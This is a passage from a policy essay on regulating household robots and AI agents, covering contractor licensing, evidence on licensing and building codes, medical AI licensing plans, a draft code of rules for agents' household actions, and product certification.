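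Suppose an owner tells a household robot to replace the hall light. The wording of the law favors treating the robot as the owner's tool, like a power drill, which needs no license. The law's definition of a person doesn't mention machines, so a robot can't itself be an unlicensed contractor, and it can't be a paid employee either.

But an owner using a drill decides where the hole goes and feels the bit slip, while one who tells an agent to "replace the light" and leaves the room has done about as much as someone who phones an electrician. A court could reasonably decide that the second owner hasn't personally done the work and so can't use that part of the exemption, though there seems to be no ruling on the question. The answer may matter little to someone who has lived in the house for a year, because the paragraph for established residents doesn't require them to do the work personally.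 It would matter more to a landlord or a recent buyer.

Treating robots as tools also has an odd effect on small jobs. California requires no license for work under $1,000 that needs no permit. FindLaw's *California Code, Business and Professions Code* shows that a handyman loses this exemption if he employs another person to help. A robot isn't a person under the statute, so a handyman could apparently send out five robots and keep the exemption.

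The answer is clearer when a remote operator does the difficult part. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 7026* defines a contractor to include anyone who alters a building "by or through others". A company that charges for the job and has an employee guide the robot's hands is altering the building through that employee. It would need a license, and it couldn't use the exemption for small jobs because it employs the operator.

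A maker whose robot works alone has a better argument, since it sold a machine and did not undertake the job. But the same definition covers anyone who "purports to have the capacity to undertake" such work, and advertising a robot that installs lights would come close to doing so. California has dealt with a similar problem involving people. The Contractors State License Board's *Owner-Builder Risks* warns owners about "consultants" who talk them into acting as their own builder to save money. According to Counsel Stack's *California § 7026.1*, a consultant who offers to do the home improvement for an owner-builder is also a contractor.

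The bigger change would be in how many people use the exemption. It now mostly serves the minority of owners who believe they can wire a light. One software update could give every household with a certain robot the ability to do such work on the same day. An exemption for handy owners may then become the usual way to get electrical work done without a license.

### Does stricter licensing improve the work?

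The best evidence on licensing in home services concerns what customers notice. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2020) studied more than a million requests on an American website where professionals bid for jobs such as plumbing, painting and pest control. Professionals could upload proof of a license, and the site displayed a badge once it had checked the proof, typically about six days later. Because professionals already had the license during the delay, comparing bids before and after the badge appeared shows the effect of telling customers about it. The badge had no detectable effect on the chance of being hired, though a first customer review did.

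The researchers also surveyed people who had recently paid for home improvements. Fewer than 1% gave licensing as one of their top three reasons for choosing someone. About 61% were sure that the person they hired had a license, but half of those found out only when they signed the contract. California's licensing board counted almost 29 million license checks on its website in 2025, far more than the number of households in the state, which may mean that consumers or businesses there are more careful.

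Farronato and colleagues scored how strict each state's rules were for each of 18 occupations, using fees, exams, minimum age, education and experience. One standard deviation on this score is roughly the difference between the rules for pest control applicators in Oregon, who pay $206 and pass two exams, and those for plumbers in Rhode Island, who also need five years of experience. Rules stricter by that amount were associated with 2.2% fewer bids per job and prices 3 to 4% higher. Customers were no more likely to leave five stars or to use the site again. The published version (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2024) has the same conclusion.

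This is good evidence that stricter licensing costs customers money and doesn't make them happier. It is weak evidence about safety, as the researchers acknowledge, because customers can't rate a fault they don't know about. Suppose one job in 1,000 leaves a dangerous hidden fault, and stricter licensing cuts this by half. Even if every affected customer discovered the fault and gave fewer than five stars, the share of five-star jobs would rise by only 0.05 percentage points. The standard error of the study's estimate, a measure of its statistical uncertainty, is four to eight times as large, at 0.2 to 0.4 points, so the study could easily have missed a halving of dangerous faults.

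It also left out states that had no statewide rules for an occupation. It therefore compared strict licensing with less strict licensing, and can't show what would happen if anyone could wire a house.

Injuries to electricians are easier to count than faults behind walls. Between 1992 and 2007, electricians' injury rate fell by more than 60%, while more states licensed them and the requirements became tougher. But when economists compared licensing rules and electricians' injuries across states, they found that licensing had no systematic effect on injuries, their severity or deaths. Federal workplace rules from the mid-1990s, which reduced work on live circuits, may explain part of the fall. The economists did find that certain state requirements were associated with wages 6 to 8% higher, and local licensing with about a further 12%. Electricians' injuries are also a poor measure of residents'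 safety, because an electrician can avoid injury and still leave loose connections in people's homes.

Electrocutions of the public are a more direct measure of whether licensing serves its purpose. In 1981, the economists Sidney Carroll and Robert Gaston found that states with more restrictive licensing had fewer electricians per capita, and that accidental electrocutions were more common where electricians were scarce. A plausible reason is that people who can't find or afford an electrician do the work themselves. The study is 45 years old, and ground-fault protection has spread widely since then. Electrocution counts also leave out fires and include accidents with power lines and farm equipment, which no household electrician could have prevented. The finding is still a warning that applies directly to robots, because a rule that kept a competent robot from working on a light fixture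 would do harm if the owner did the work instead.

None of these outcomes measures whether the wiring was sound. To find out, researchers would have to open walls in states with different rules, or at least compare inspection results, but studies of licensing have mostly used existing data.

### Australia's home insulation program

Strict entry rules may add little, but an Australian insulation program shows the risk of having almost none. In February 2009, during the financial crisis, the federal government offered to pay up to A$1,600 per home for ceiling insulation, aiming to create jobs quickly. Installers had previously insulated perhaps 70,000 existing homes a year. From mid-2009 to February 2010 they insulated more than a million, and thousands of new firms entered a business that most states did not license.

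An early plan would have required training for every installer. The government then dropped this requirement for installers working under a trained supervisor, but did not clearly define how closely the supervisor had to watch them. Four young installers died, the youngest aged 16. Three died from electric shocks, two of them while fastening foil insulation with metal staples, which can pierce a hidden cable and make the whole sheet live. The fourth collapsed from heat after working in a roof. Authorities also linked more than 200 house fires to the program.

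The government ended the program in February 2010 and had to offer safety checks for about 50,000 homes with foil in their ceilings. In 2014, a royal commission led by Ian Hanger concluded that a properly designed program would have prevented the deaths.

Lack of training was only part of the problem. The subsidy rewarded speed, and foil fastened with metal staples was dangerous in old houses. The number of fires is also hard to interpret, because installers were insulating more than ten times as many homes as before, so the rate per home may not have risen. But the installers who died from shocks were working near live cables, and one of the first things an apprentice electrician learns is to switch off the power before starting work.

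Australia needed several months to assemble its inexperienced workforce. A robot maker could create one overnight with an update, and every robot would have the same gaps in its training. That seems a strong reason to require some entry test for robots that do electrical work, even though the evidence for making human licensing stricter is poor.

### Who would hold the license?

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Andrew Koh, an economist, suggest in *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) that markets may need "a digital analog of occupational licensing". They have in mind special training and testing for agents that work in fields such as law, finance or critical infrastructure. Homes aren't among their examples. They leave open whether governments or private bodies should do the licensing, and how the rules should change as agents improve.

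Registration would come first. In Hadfield and Koh's chapter, every agent that makes contracts could have a registered person or company that is legally accountable for what it does. They see a difficulty in this, because the law seldom holds people liable for actions they could neither foresee nor prevent. A more radical option would treat the agent like a corporation, with assets that a court could seize. This seems needlessly roundabout for a household robot, since the company that makes or operates it already has assets.

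A state that wanted to license robots for electrical work would have at least four possible license holders.

The model version, meaning one release of the robot's software, is the closest equivalent to the worker. Examining it would test the software that goes into homes. But a version can't answer a complaint or pay for a repair, and its maker may replace it within weeks. The same software might also work well with one pair of robot hands and badly with another.

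The maker can correct the software, and usually has the most money and the best information. But it may never learn what the house looks like, and there may be several makers. Tau's cleaning robots, for example, run on hardware from Unitree, and a third company could supply the language model. If a light fixture falls, each company can blame the other two.

The operating firm is the company that takes the customer's order and sends the robot. It chooses the jobs, hires the remote operators and has a business in the state, much like an ordinary contractor. It may be unable to examine the software it uses, but contractors don't test the circuit breakers they install either. But when a household uses its own robot, there is no operating firm to license.

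A remote operator who steers the robot's hands is doing the work and should need the same certification as an electrician on site. Supervising a robot that works by itself is harder to classify. If California treated the robot as a trainee, its supervisor would have to be in the house and could watch only one robot, which would remove most of the savings. One reason for the rule is that a remote operator can't smell hot insulation. Another is that the state board can't enforce its rules against an operator in another country.

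For hired robots, the best fit is probably California's existing arrangement for contractors. The operating firm would hold the license, which would list the software versions and electrical tasks allowed, and a certified electrician would qualify the firm. A known weakness of this arrangement is that qualifiers can be absent from the work. The Contractors State License Board includes "absentee" qualifiers among its complaint categories, and its staff have proposed that anyone who qualifies more than two licenses should post a separate bond for each. An electrician who qualified a fleet of robots in 5,000 homes would, by design, be absent from nearly all of them.

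### What medicine has tried

Medicine has the most detailed plans for licensing AI. In November 2025, Eric Bressman and three co-authors proposed in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that regulators treat generative AI somewhat like a clinician. Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, compares the proposed process with clinician licensing step by step. The AI would take an exam for each defined skill, then go through a supervised pilot at an accredited health system, which the proposal compares to a doctor's residency. Its license would specify which tasks it may do, for which patients, and with how much independence. Each hospital would decide separately whether to use it, as hospitals now decide which operations a surgeon may perform there.

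The AI would retake updated tests every year. A digital licensing board could put it on probation, require a patch, or suspend or revoke its license, and would publish any such action. The supervising clinician and the hospital would be liable for harm from high-risk or restricted uses, while the developer would be liable where the AI worked more independently.

In April 2026, Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel published a similar plan in *JAMA*. Bergman told Penn LDI that an AI for primary care would have to score at least as well as the median recent test-taker on all three parts of the American medical licensing exam. It would then treat patients in one clinic under review, and get a license only for defined tasks in that setting, renewable every year or two. Bergman argues that the risk comes more from how a clinic uses a model than from the model itself. He cites a commercial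 tool for predicting sepsis, which showed that a vendor's good results don't guarantee good results in a particular hospital. The same seems true of houses, since test results from one simulated home carried over poorly to others.

Two parts of these plans would need changing for the trades. One is the written exam, which would reveal almost nothing about a robot electrician's ability. A current language model could probably pass California's trade examination, but the state accepts a written test from people only because they have already done years of hands-on work. A robot would need a practical test with old fixtures, brittle wires and a mislabeled breaker.

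Counting hours wouldn't work either, because a fleet of 1,000 robots would complete an electrician's 8,000 hours of training in a single eight-hour day. A trainee's four years include winters, several employers, many kinds of building and callbacks for earlier mistakes, and a fleet would encounter very little of that in a day. A sensible requirement would specify how varied the homes must be and how long the work must have held up.

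On October 5, 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterward for the next 400, and then checks only a weekly sample. Utah had already let another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medications.

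Utah's approach is effectively an apprenticeship, with a narrow scope and supervision that loosens in stages. Prescriptions are easier to supervise than a robot's electrical work, because a doctor can read a proposed prescription before anything happens and a patient can stop using a cream. Nobody can approve a robot's hand movements one at a time in the same way, and checking a wire connection afterward means taking the fixture down again. Whether 100 or 500 good results are enough is a statistical question that also arises with inspections. The trades can still follow Utah's sequence, starting with a few low-risk tasks that a person checks one by one and allowing more independence only after the results are in.

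### Laws against AI in licensed work

Other states have moved to keep AI out of licensed occupations. In August 2025, Illinois prohibited companies from offering AI therapy, though licensed therapists may use AI for administrative work. Nevada passed a similar law that year. California forbids AI products from suggesting that their advice comes from a licensed health professional when it doesn't, and Oregon reserves the title of nurse for humans. A New York bill introduced in 2025, S7263, would make a chatbot's owner liable for advice that, if a person gave it, would count as unlicensed practice of a profession such as medicine, law or engineering.

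These measures don't cover electricians or plumbers. The health laws name health occupations, and the New York bill applies to a list of professions licensed by the state, whereas electricians there are licensed by cities. At least one bill in Congress would do the opposite and license AI to prescribe drugs, according to Penn LDI. In September 2026, the Contractors State License Board reviewed ten California bills that affected its work, on subjects from disaster debris to interior designers, but none was about AI.

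One reason is surely timing, since chatbots already give medical advice and robots don't yet replace light fixtures. A ban modeled on the health laws would also fail to address the work itself, because most of those laws regulate what an AI tells people or what it calls itself, and a robot could wire a light badly without claiming to be an electrician. For companies that sell the service, contractor law already goes further than these bills would. It is less clear how that law applies to owners who use their own robots.

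### What revocation would deter

Licensing works partly because license holders have something to lose. A California electrician has put four or more years into qualifying and lives on the income, so most electricians have a reason to be careful even when nobody is looking. A robot has no livelihood or years of effort at stake, so threatening to revoke its license won't make it more careful.

A robot's maker has plenty to lose if the robot's license is suspended. If 10,000 households subscribed to 1X's NEO at $499 a month and a suspension let them stop paying, the company would lose about $5 million a month, which should persuade it to test its software. Suspending a faulty software version could also protect every home that uses it, whereas revoking an electrician's license protects only that electrician's future customers. The maker might be able to switch off the function remotely the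 same day. The painter in Los Angeles was back at work two months after investigators caught him. A robot that checked its license status before starting a job would be easier to stop, at least if its software came from a company that still controlled it. Owners who ran their own copy of an openly available model could ignore the suspension.

The reply is right, but a penalty works only if it applies to something the maker can't easily replace. Contractors sometimes abandon a business with a bad record and start another. A company could do this more easily by retiring a software version and releasing nearly the same one under a new number. Penalties would have to stay with the maker or operating firm from one version to the next.

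Delay is a bigger obstacle. AI companies now replace their leading models within months, and revoking a contractor's license in California takes more than two years on average. By the time a hearing officer had ruled on a version, probably no home would still be using it. A faster procedure at the same board is more promising. Since 2023, a special unit, which began with solar installers, has given contractors with many complaints 30 days to resolve the violations and change how they do business or face an accusation. Thirty days is a reasonable time to fix and retest software, if the dangerous function stays off in the meantime.

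Regulators may also hesitate to suspend a license. Suspending one heating contractor in January inconveniences a few dozen customers, but suspending the agent that controls heating in 100,000 homes could do more damage than the fault that prompted it, unless each home can fall back on an ordinary thermostat. If the state can't revoke a license without causing serious harm, the threat of revocation would do little to deter violations.

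### Licensing the three jobs

A trade license would be hard to justify for a hired robot cleaner. Human cleaners don't need one, and the special dangers of a robot cleaner, such as falling on a child or filming the bedroom, have little to do with skill at cleaning. Registration would be enough to tell the state which firm sent the robot and who is responsible for it. The one exception in existing law is California's definition of a contractor, which includes cleaning a building in connection with construction work, so a company that sends robots to clean up after a remodel may already need a license.

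Licensing has the most to offer for jobs like replacing the ceiling light. If a company sends the robot, the company should hold an electrical license, and any operator who guides the robot's hands should be a certified electrician. If the household owns the robot, the most practical place for a control is in the robot itself. The maker could disable electrical work until a state had tested the robot on specific tasks, and then enable only those tasks. A state might allow robots to replace a fixture on an existing circuit years before it allows them to add a new circuit. The test should compare the robot with whoever would otherwise do the work, which is sometimes an electrician and sometimes the owner standing on a chair with the power still on.

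An agent that manages an empty house mostly does what residents do, such as turning down the heating or letting in a dog walker, and nobody needs a license for that. California does require a license to maintain or service heating equipment that is fixed to a building, so a company whose agent remotely diagnosed a furnace and changed its burner settings might need a heating contractor's license. A licensing exam would be of little use for the agent's other tasks. Whether it unlocks the door for the right person, for example, depends on that house's sensors and the permissions its owners chose, and the exam would cover neither.

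## Codes: how the work must be done

A building code applies to the work itself every time, whoever does it, whereas a licensing exam tests a worker once. A code is therefore better suited than a license to governing an agent's everyday actions, such as unlocking a door or turning on an oven.

### From a committee to a kitchen

Private organizations write most of the rules. The two main ones are the National Fire Protection Association, which writes the electrical code, and the International Code Council, a nonprofit founded in 1994. The Council drafts the model codes, including one for houses, on which most other construction rules are based. None of these codes has legal force until a state or city adopts it.

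The International Code Council also works on a three-year cycle. Anyone can propose a change, with a reason and an estimate of what it will add to construction costs. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, committees hold hearings, and public employees, many of them building officials, then vote on the contested changes. EC&M's *Top 25 Changes to the 2026 National Electrical Code* counts 3,933 public proposals for the latest edition of the electrical code.

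California has to adopt current model codes, according to the California Building Standards Commission, and its 2025 electrical code adopts the 2023 national edition. The new rules apply to permit applications filed since January 1, 2026 (Pasadena Now, 2025), about four months after the 2026 national edition came out. Cities adopt the state code by ordinance and may amend it. The ordinance of the City of Pico Rivera, near Los Angeles, covers the "use and other operation" of wiring and appliances as well as their installation, so a local code for how machines behave in a home would have some precedent.

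The private bodies keep much of the drafting power. When someone asked for different wording on energy management systems, the California Building Standards Commission (2024) replied that its amendments apply only to state and public university buildings. It recommended proposing the change to the National Fire Protection Association for the next edition.

To hold down housing costs, California has frozen state and local building standards for residential units from October 1, 2025, to June 1, 2031 (California Building Standards Commission, 2025). NAHB's *California Tackles Housing Costs with Building Code Freeze, Permitting Reforms* (2025) notes exceptions for emergencies and wildfire protection. The 2026 electrical code will therefore probably not apply to most California homes before 2031.

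A new code also doesn't require changes to most existing buildings. The 1950s house in Oakland could lawfully keep its old kitchen wiring until the owner decided to change it. Software could be different, because one update can bring every agent under a new rule on the same day. But an update can't add missing hardware, such as a start button on an oven built without one.

### Do codes reduce losses?

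Hurricane Andrew destroyed about 25,000 homes in Florida in 1992 and revealed decades of poor construction. Florida responded with a strict statewide code for new buildings. *Economic Effectiveness of Implementing a Statewide Building Code* (Simmons, Czajkowski and Done, 2018) measured the code's effect using ten years of insurance losses. According to The Journalist's Resource's *Building codes pay for themselves in disaster-prone regions*, the data included 593,663 claims from about an eighth of Florida's homes and wind records for 18 tropical cyclones. The study compared houses built before and after the change and found that the code cut windstorm losses by up to 72%. The code saved $6 for every dollar it added to construction costs and paid for itself in about eight years.

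The saving is less certain than the reduction in damage. A working paper by the same team a year earlier put it at $2.37 per dollar over 50 years, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumptions. A house built in 2003 also had a newer roof than an older house when the storms came, which may explain some of the difference in damage.

A study of California's wildfire rules deals with that problem better. After a firestorm in the Oakland hills killed 25 people in 1991, the state required fire-resistant roofs in hazardous areas, and in 2008 it added rules for walls, vents, windows and decks. For *Mandated vs. Voluntary Adaptation to Natural Disasters*, Baylis and Boomhower (2021) assembled records of 55,408 single-family homes that 112 wildfires reached in California and four other western states. The fires destroyed 39% of these homes. The economists compared houses of different ages on the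 same street in the same fire, which largely removes differences in wind, terrain and how soon fire engines arrived.

A house built in 2008 or later under the California codes was about 16 percentage points less likely to burn down than one built in 1990, a reduction of 40%. Where no wildfire code applied, newer houses did little or no better than older ones, so newness alone can't explain the result. A house less than 10 meters from one built to the code was also about 2.5 percentage points less likely to be destroyed. Owners have little reason to count that benefit to their neighbors when deciding whether to pay for a better roof, which is a good argument for making the roof compulsory. The version published in a leading economics journal, Baylis and Boomhower (2026), reaches the same conclusions about the houses and their neighbors.

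The case is weaker for existing houses. Baylis and Boomhower estimate that full retrofits are worth the cost only where the fire hazard is extreme. California's roofing rule avoids much of that expense because it applies only when an owner replaces more than half the roof in a year, which may not happen for decades.

Newer rules are not always better. Dehring and Halek (2013), in *Coastal Building Codes and Hurricane Damage*, studied coastal houses after Hurricane Charley struck Florida in 2004. In one flood zone, houses built under federal flood insurance rules had more damage than similar houses built earlier, because the federal rules allowed weaker foundations and lower floors than the old county code. Czajkowski, Simmons and Done (2017), in *Demonstrating the Intensive Benefit to the Local Implementation*, stress that how much a code reduces risk also depends on how intensively local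 officials adopt and enforce it.

Storms and wildfires are unusually good tests of a code because they strike thousands of houses at once and leave damage that is easy to count. Bad wiring causes trouble one house at a time, as would many of an agent's mistakes. The evidence supports mandatory rules for dangers that engineers understand well, but it can't show how good the first rules for household robots would be.

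### Rules without a price

The Cato Institute complains that the International Code Council adopts code changes without comparing their benefits with their costs. Proposers must estimate the construction cost, but they don't have to put a value on the injuries or damage a rule would prevent. One recent proposal would have required audiovisual communication equipment in elevators for passengers who can't hear. The paperwork for new buildings described it as a clarification that cost nothing, while the paperwork for existing buildings put the cost of the same change at up to $5,000 for each new elevator.

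The voting doesn't help much. In the 2019 cycle, nearly 2,300 public employees cast close to 370,000 votes, or about 160 each, on subjects from plumbing to fire doors. Few of them could have studied more than a small fraction of the proposals.

States do sometimes reject an expensive rule. The model code for houses has required fire sprinklers since 2009, but only California and Maryland have made them compulsory statewide, and 29 states forbid their cities to require them. In Minnesota, a committee reviews changes to the electrical code before the state adopts them (Minnesota Department of Labor and Industry, 2026). Still, the complaint seems fair. The Florida and California studies found, years after adoption, that two codes were good value, but most individual rules never get such a study.

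This weakness would be worse in a code for agents, because there are few accidents from which to estimate the benefits. A code that is too strict could also do harm. Rules that make new houses expensive keep people in older and often less safe ones. Similarly, if a code makes an agent ask for permission 20 times a day, its owner will soon approve requests without reading them.

### A tape measure or a result

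A code can prescribe a method or a result. The 2026 National Electrical Code prescribes a method when it forbids outlets within 24 inches below a kitchen countertop. EC&M explains that children had been burned after pulling on appliance cords that hung from islands and peninsulas. The 2023 edition was meant to prevent this but accidentally still allowed builders to add optional outlets in the same places, so the 2026 edition forbids those too. An inspector can check this rule with a tape measure, but it also applies in homes where no child ever visits.

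Under a performance rule in the same edition, systems that manage a home's electrical load must keep the wires and equipment they control from overloading. The maker decides which appliances to slow down and how to calculate it.

The countertop rule took three years to fix because its drafters had missed a case. A performance rule is less prone to that kind of mistake, but someone has to be able to check whether the result was achieved. A current sensor can check an electrical load in a fraction of a second. It is much harder to judge whether a newly finished wall will stay dry for 15 years.

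New Zealand replaced its prescriptive building rules with a performance code on January 1, 1993, a change that proved very expensive. Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry* recounts that the country hoped for more innovation and efficiency. The code required outside walls to keep out water that could cause undue dampness or damage. Builders could follow a published method, or propose their own and persuade the local council or a private certifier that it would work.

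Buyers then began to favour Mediterranean-style houses with smooth plaster walls and no eaves. In many of them, rain got in at the joints and rotted the timber frames. *Weathertight homes*, a case study by MBIE, the government ministry responsible for building, gives a consensus estimate of 42,000 affected buildings and a total cost of NZ$11.3 billion, or about NZ$270,000 per building.

Hunn, Bond and Kernohan (2002), in *Report of the Overview Group on the Weathertightness of Buildings*, described how the checks had failed. Officials only had to be "satisfied on reasonable grounds" that a building complied, and no law required them to inspect it. They relied heavily on appraisals of individual cladding products, although the leaks often came from the joints between products. There was little sign that anyone inspected the wall before the cladding went on. Some councils judged their staff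 by how quickly they issued approvals.

The vague wording also changed what officials checked. The clauses on moisture and durability were so hard to administer that people avoided them, according to Hunn and colleagues. Checking shifted toward subjects such as structural strength, where the code gave definite criteria, and the houses were strong enough but leaked.

Performance rules weren't the only cause. MBIE also blames a building boom, design fashions and the end of the old apprenticeship system. Hunn and colleagues noticed that large housing companies using tried and tested designs had generally escaped the problem, though they built in the same years and under the same code. In 2004, New Zealand adopted a more cautious regime that was still performance-based. *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*, a study of the failure, argues that the old rules contained knowledge gained through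 long trial and error, and that the country discarded them without building institutions to replace that knowledge.

A clause requiring agents to "operate the home safely" would be too vague to check. Every maker could sincerely claim to comply, and officials would have no basis for disputing the claim until an agent caused harm.

### Software that replaces a bigger cable

American electrical rules already allow software to help protect a house's wiring from overload. Suppose a new house needs 121 amperes by the code's usual calculation, but the utility can supply only 100. The traditional solution is a larger supply, which can be expensive. The 2026 code instead allows a power control system, a device that measures the current and reduces certain loads before the wires overload.

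In *Load Control*, Ode (2026) works through the code's own example, in which the largest adjustable load is a 50-ampere car charger. The total load is 29,040 volt-amperes, or 121 amperes at 240 volts, and the charger accounts for 12,000 volt-amperes of it. Because the system can cut the charger's draw to zero, the designer may count it as zero, which leaves 17,040 volt-amperes, or 71 amperes. A qualified person sets the system's limit at 80 amperes, which is 80% of the main breaker's rating. If the rest of the house is drawing 60 amperes, the car gets no more than 20 and charges more slowly.

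The conditions matter more than the arithmetic, and Hofkin lists them in *Article 130 Energy Management Systems*, written for the laboratory UL Solutions. A recognized laboratory must have certified the system for preventing overloads, which is a stricter test than the one for saving energy. If the system fails, it must enter a controlled state that its maker defined in advance, and it must not trip the breakers of circuits it doesn't manage. Only qualified technicians may change the overload settings. A label must be posted so that the next electrician knows software is controlling the circuits.

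The last two conditions address an old weakness. Ode (2026) recalls in *The 411 on EMS and PCS* that, before the code covered such systems, designers could leave a load out of their calculations if it was unlikely to run at the same time as another, but the user could press a bypass button and overload the supply. Many owners of home agents will be similarly tempted to override the agents' limits.

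The code is much weaker on hacking. It refers to cybersecurity standards only in informational notes, which are not binding. EC&M's *Key Revisions to Chapter 1 of the 2026 NEC* says that the people who revise the code agree on the importance of cybersecurity but not on what the code should do about it.

California's current code already accepts load control in a simpler form. The 2023 national text, which Leviton reprints, lets a designer use the energy management system's maximum setting in the load calculation. EC&M notes that this section contained few technical requirements. Because of the freeze, California may allow this practice in homes for years before it adopts the fuller set of conditions.

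Load control is an easy case for software because the danger depends on one number, which a cheap sensor can measure, and turning down a car charger harms nobody. If everything else fails, the main breaker still cuts the power. Few of a household agent's other tasks have this much protection.

### A draft code for agent actions

Some pieces of a code for agents already exist. In 2024, Google DeepMind published a "robot constitution" for a fleet of office robots. It prohibited the language model that chose the robots' tasks from selecting any that involved people, animals, sharp objects or electrical appliances. The robots also stopped when the force on their joints passed a limit, and a supervisor nearby could switch them off. These rules would exclude most housework, but combining written rules with physical limits is a sound starting point.

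A first code for homes could borrow from that constitution, from existing ovens and locks, and from the load-control rules:

1. An adult must be in the kitchen while an agent runs a burner, and at home while a hired robot works. An agent may start an oven in an empty house only if someone has pressed the oven's remote-start button that day.
2. An agent may unlock an outside door only after a resident confirms with a PIN or phone, or for a named visitor at a time that a resident approved in advance. Text in an email, calendar entry or web page never counts as approval.
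3. An agent may set the heating only between 55 and 80 degrees Fahrenheit, and the thermostat must enforce these limits itself.
4. Before shutting off water, gas or an electrical circuit, an agent must ask a resident. If nobody answers within two minutes, it may shut off water or gas but not a circuit.
5. When a person is within reach, a robot must keep its speed and force below the limits in its product standard, unless an adult has asked it to hold or lift someone.
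6. Before touching a wire, a robot must turn off and lock the breaker, try its voltage tester on a live outlet, test the wires, and try the tester on the live outlet again.
7. When an agent loses its connection or a sensor it depends on, each device must go to a state chosen in advance. Heating returns to an ordinary thermostat, the oven turns off, and outside doors stay locked but open by hand from inside. A robot puts down what it is carrying and sits.

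The hired cleaning robot could follow most of these rules easily. It has no need to cook, unlock doors or shut off the water, and Tau already requires an adult at home. The seventh rule is more difficult. The robot shouldn't sit down if its operator's connection fails while it is carrying a vase downstairs or a toddler is standing behind it. It also needs enough software of its own to put the vase down, even if a person normally makes every decision. The fifth rule depends on force limits that suit children, which factory standards don't include.

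For the ceiling light, the sixth rule is the most useful. Electricians test the tester twice because a dead battery gives the same reading as a dead wire. A robot can follow the sequence every time without getting bored, and its log can be used to prove that it did. The agent code doesn't need to cover how to join the conductors or support the fixture, because the electrical code already does and applies to anyone who does the work.

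But the rules also interfere with one another. The breaker for the hall may also feed a freezer, a relative's medical equipment or the home's internet router. Under the fourth rule the robot asks the resident first, which helps if the resident knows what is on the circuit. If the answer is wrong and the router goes off, the robot has cut its own connection. The seventh rule then requires it to put down the fixture and sit, even though it is on a ladder with wires hanging from the ceiling. To reach a safe state in this job, the robot would have to secure the fixture, cap the wires, leave the breaker off and climb down. Each hazardous task needs its own safe state, which a maker would have to define and test before selling the function.

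On a winter weekday, the temperature limits would protect the pipes in the empty house. They would do less for a grandmother who stayed in bed and has no phone to show she is home, because 55 degrees is within the limits but far too cold for her. The agent can manage the dog walker's noon visit if she enters her own code at the door, but if it just unlocks the door at the agreed time, it lets in whoever is there.

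None of the seven rules requires the agent to lock the door after the last resident leaves, and every model that ElMallah and colleagues tested failed to lock it. A code should include duties as well as prohibitions, and this duty is easy to write.

The rules allow the oven to start at 5:30 because somebody pressed the button that morning. But the dish has been sitting in an unheated oven for more than nine hours, and if it contains chicken, it could make the family ill. An eighth rule could limit the wait to two hours, the usual advice for perishable food. Somebody would then find another case the drafters had missed, as builders found the gap in the countertop rule.

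An agent that detects a possible leak can reasonably shut off the water if nobody answers within two minutes. Shutting it off because of a tipped watering can does little harm, while waiting all afternoon for an answer about a burst pipe could ruin a ceiling. In some newer California houses, though, the same valve may also feed the fire sprinklers, so the rule would have to exclude that valve.

### The child near the stove

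The rules that work best in these tests concern a temperature, a button, a sequence of steps or a named person at a given time. A device can check these, and an investigator can check them again afterward. Other harms depend on what is happening in the room, as when a harmless lit burner becomes dangerous because a three-year-old has pulled a chair up to the stove.

The countertop rule offers one way around this. An electrical code can't detect a child reaching for a cord, so the drafters removed the outlet from every kitchen. The draft does much the same by requiring an adult near any burner that an agent runs. A robot that can't cook unsupervised is less useful to a busy family or a disabled person who lives alone, but the requirement avoids relying on the agent's judgment at the most dangerous moment.

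The alternative is a performance rule that an agent must not run a burner when a child is within reach. Suppose that agents in 100,000 homes each light one burner a day, that a child is within reach one time in 50, and that the agents fail to notice 1% of those children. They will then light 20 burners a day (100,000 × 0.02 × 0.01) beside a child they have missed. Most of those children will come to no harm. If the agents also mistakenly detect a child 1% of the time when none is there, about 980 households a day will have to wait to cook. A better detector would reduce both numbers, and at some level of accuracy the performance rule would become the better choice, particularly if the adults it replaced were often distracted.

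A code could reasonably require an agent to turn off the stove when a smoke alarm sounds, even if somebody is cooking, although ElMallah and colleagues' test counts that as a mistake. People's patience limits how much caution a code can require, because they take the batteries out of smoke alarms that go off too often and would disable an overcautious agent just as readily.

A performance rule in a code has to specify the test, the homes in which to run it and the highest acceptable error rate. New Zealand's clause on damp walls specified too little of this. *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation* suggests treating new technologies as explicit experiments when nobody can predict how they will perform in use. For cooking agents, that could mean a few hundred volunteer households, an adult required in the kitchen at first, and a published count of every child the agent failed to notice. The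 state could then relax the adult-presence requirement only for agents that had passed.

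## Product certification: approving a machine and its later updates

A state can require cooking agents to pass a test, but the result means little unless the agent in the kitchen is the same as the one that passed. Regulation of the building trades handles this for hardware through listing, the laboratory certification behind the mark on a circuit breaker. Listing works for products that don't change after they leave the factory, but less well for a robot whose maker changes the software every few weeks.

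### How a product gets its mark

The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) decides which private laboratories may certify products for workplaces, and local inspectors generally accept the same laboratories for homes. A laboratory must be independent of the companies that make and sell the product. The laboratory first tests a sample or prototype against a published American safety standard, according to OSHA's *Certification of Workplace Products by Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories* (2010). If the sample passes, the laboratory inspects the factory to confirm that the production line makes the same product. It then certifies the product and lets the maker put the laboratory's mark on each unit.

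The factory visits continue after that. According to UL's *Follow-Up Services*, inspectors arrive unannounced, pick a product at random from the line and check it against the certification requirements. If anything differs, they issue a notice. The electrical code's definition of a listed product, which the training company Mike Holt Enterprises reprints, includes these periodic inspections.

The CE mark on many imported products usually means much less than a listing. UL's *Code Authority FAQs* describes it as typically the maker's own declaration that a product meets European law, often with no outside testing or factory visits. A humanoid robot with only a CE mark is not listed.

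Products are also listed on the assumption that people will install and use them properly. The electrical code requires people to follow any instructions that come with the listing (quoted in jar546, *NEC 110.3(B) Explained*, a post on a forum for building officials). Some electric baseboard heaters have instructions against mounting them below an outlet, where an appliance cord could hang against the hot metal. An installer must follow these instructions even where the rest of the code would allow an outlet above the heater. The 2026 edition also requires that following the instructions produce an installation that complies with the code, according to the Minnesota Department of Labor and Industry's *Summary of Significant 2026 NEC Changes* (2025). Manufacturers can therefore add restrictions but can't waive those in the code.

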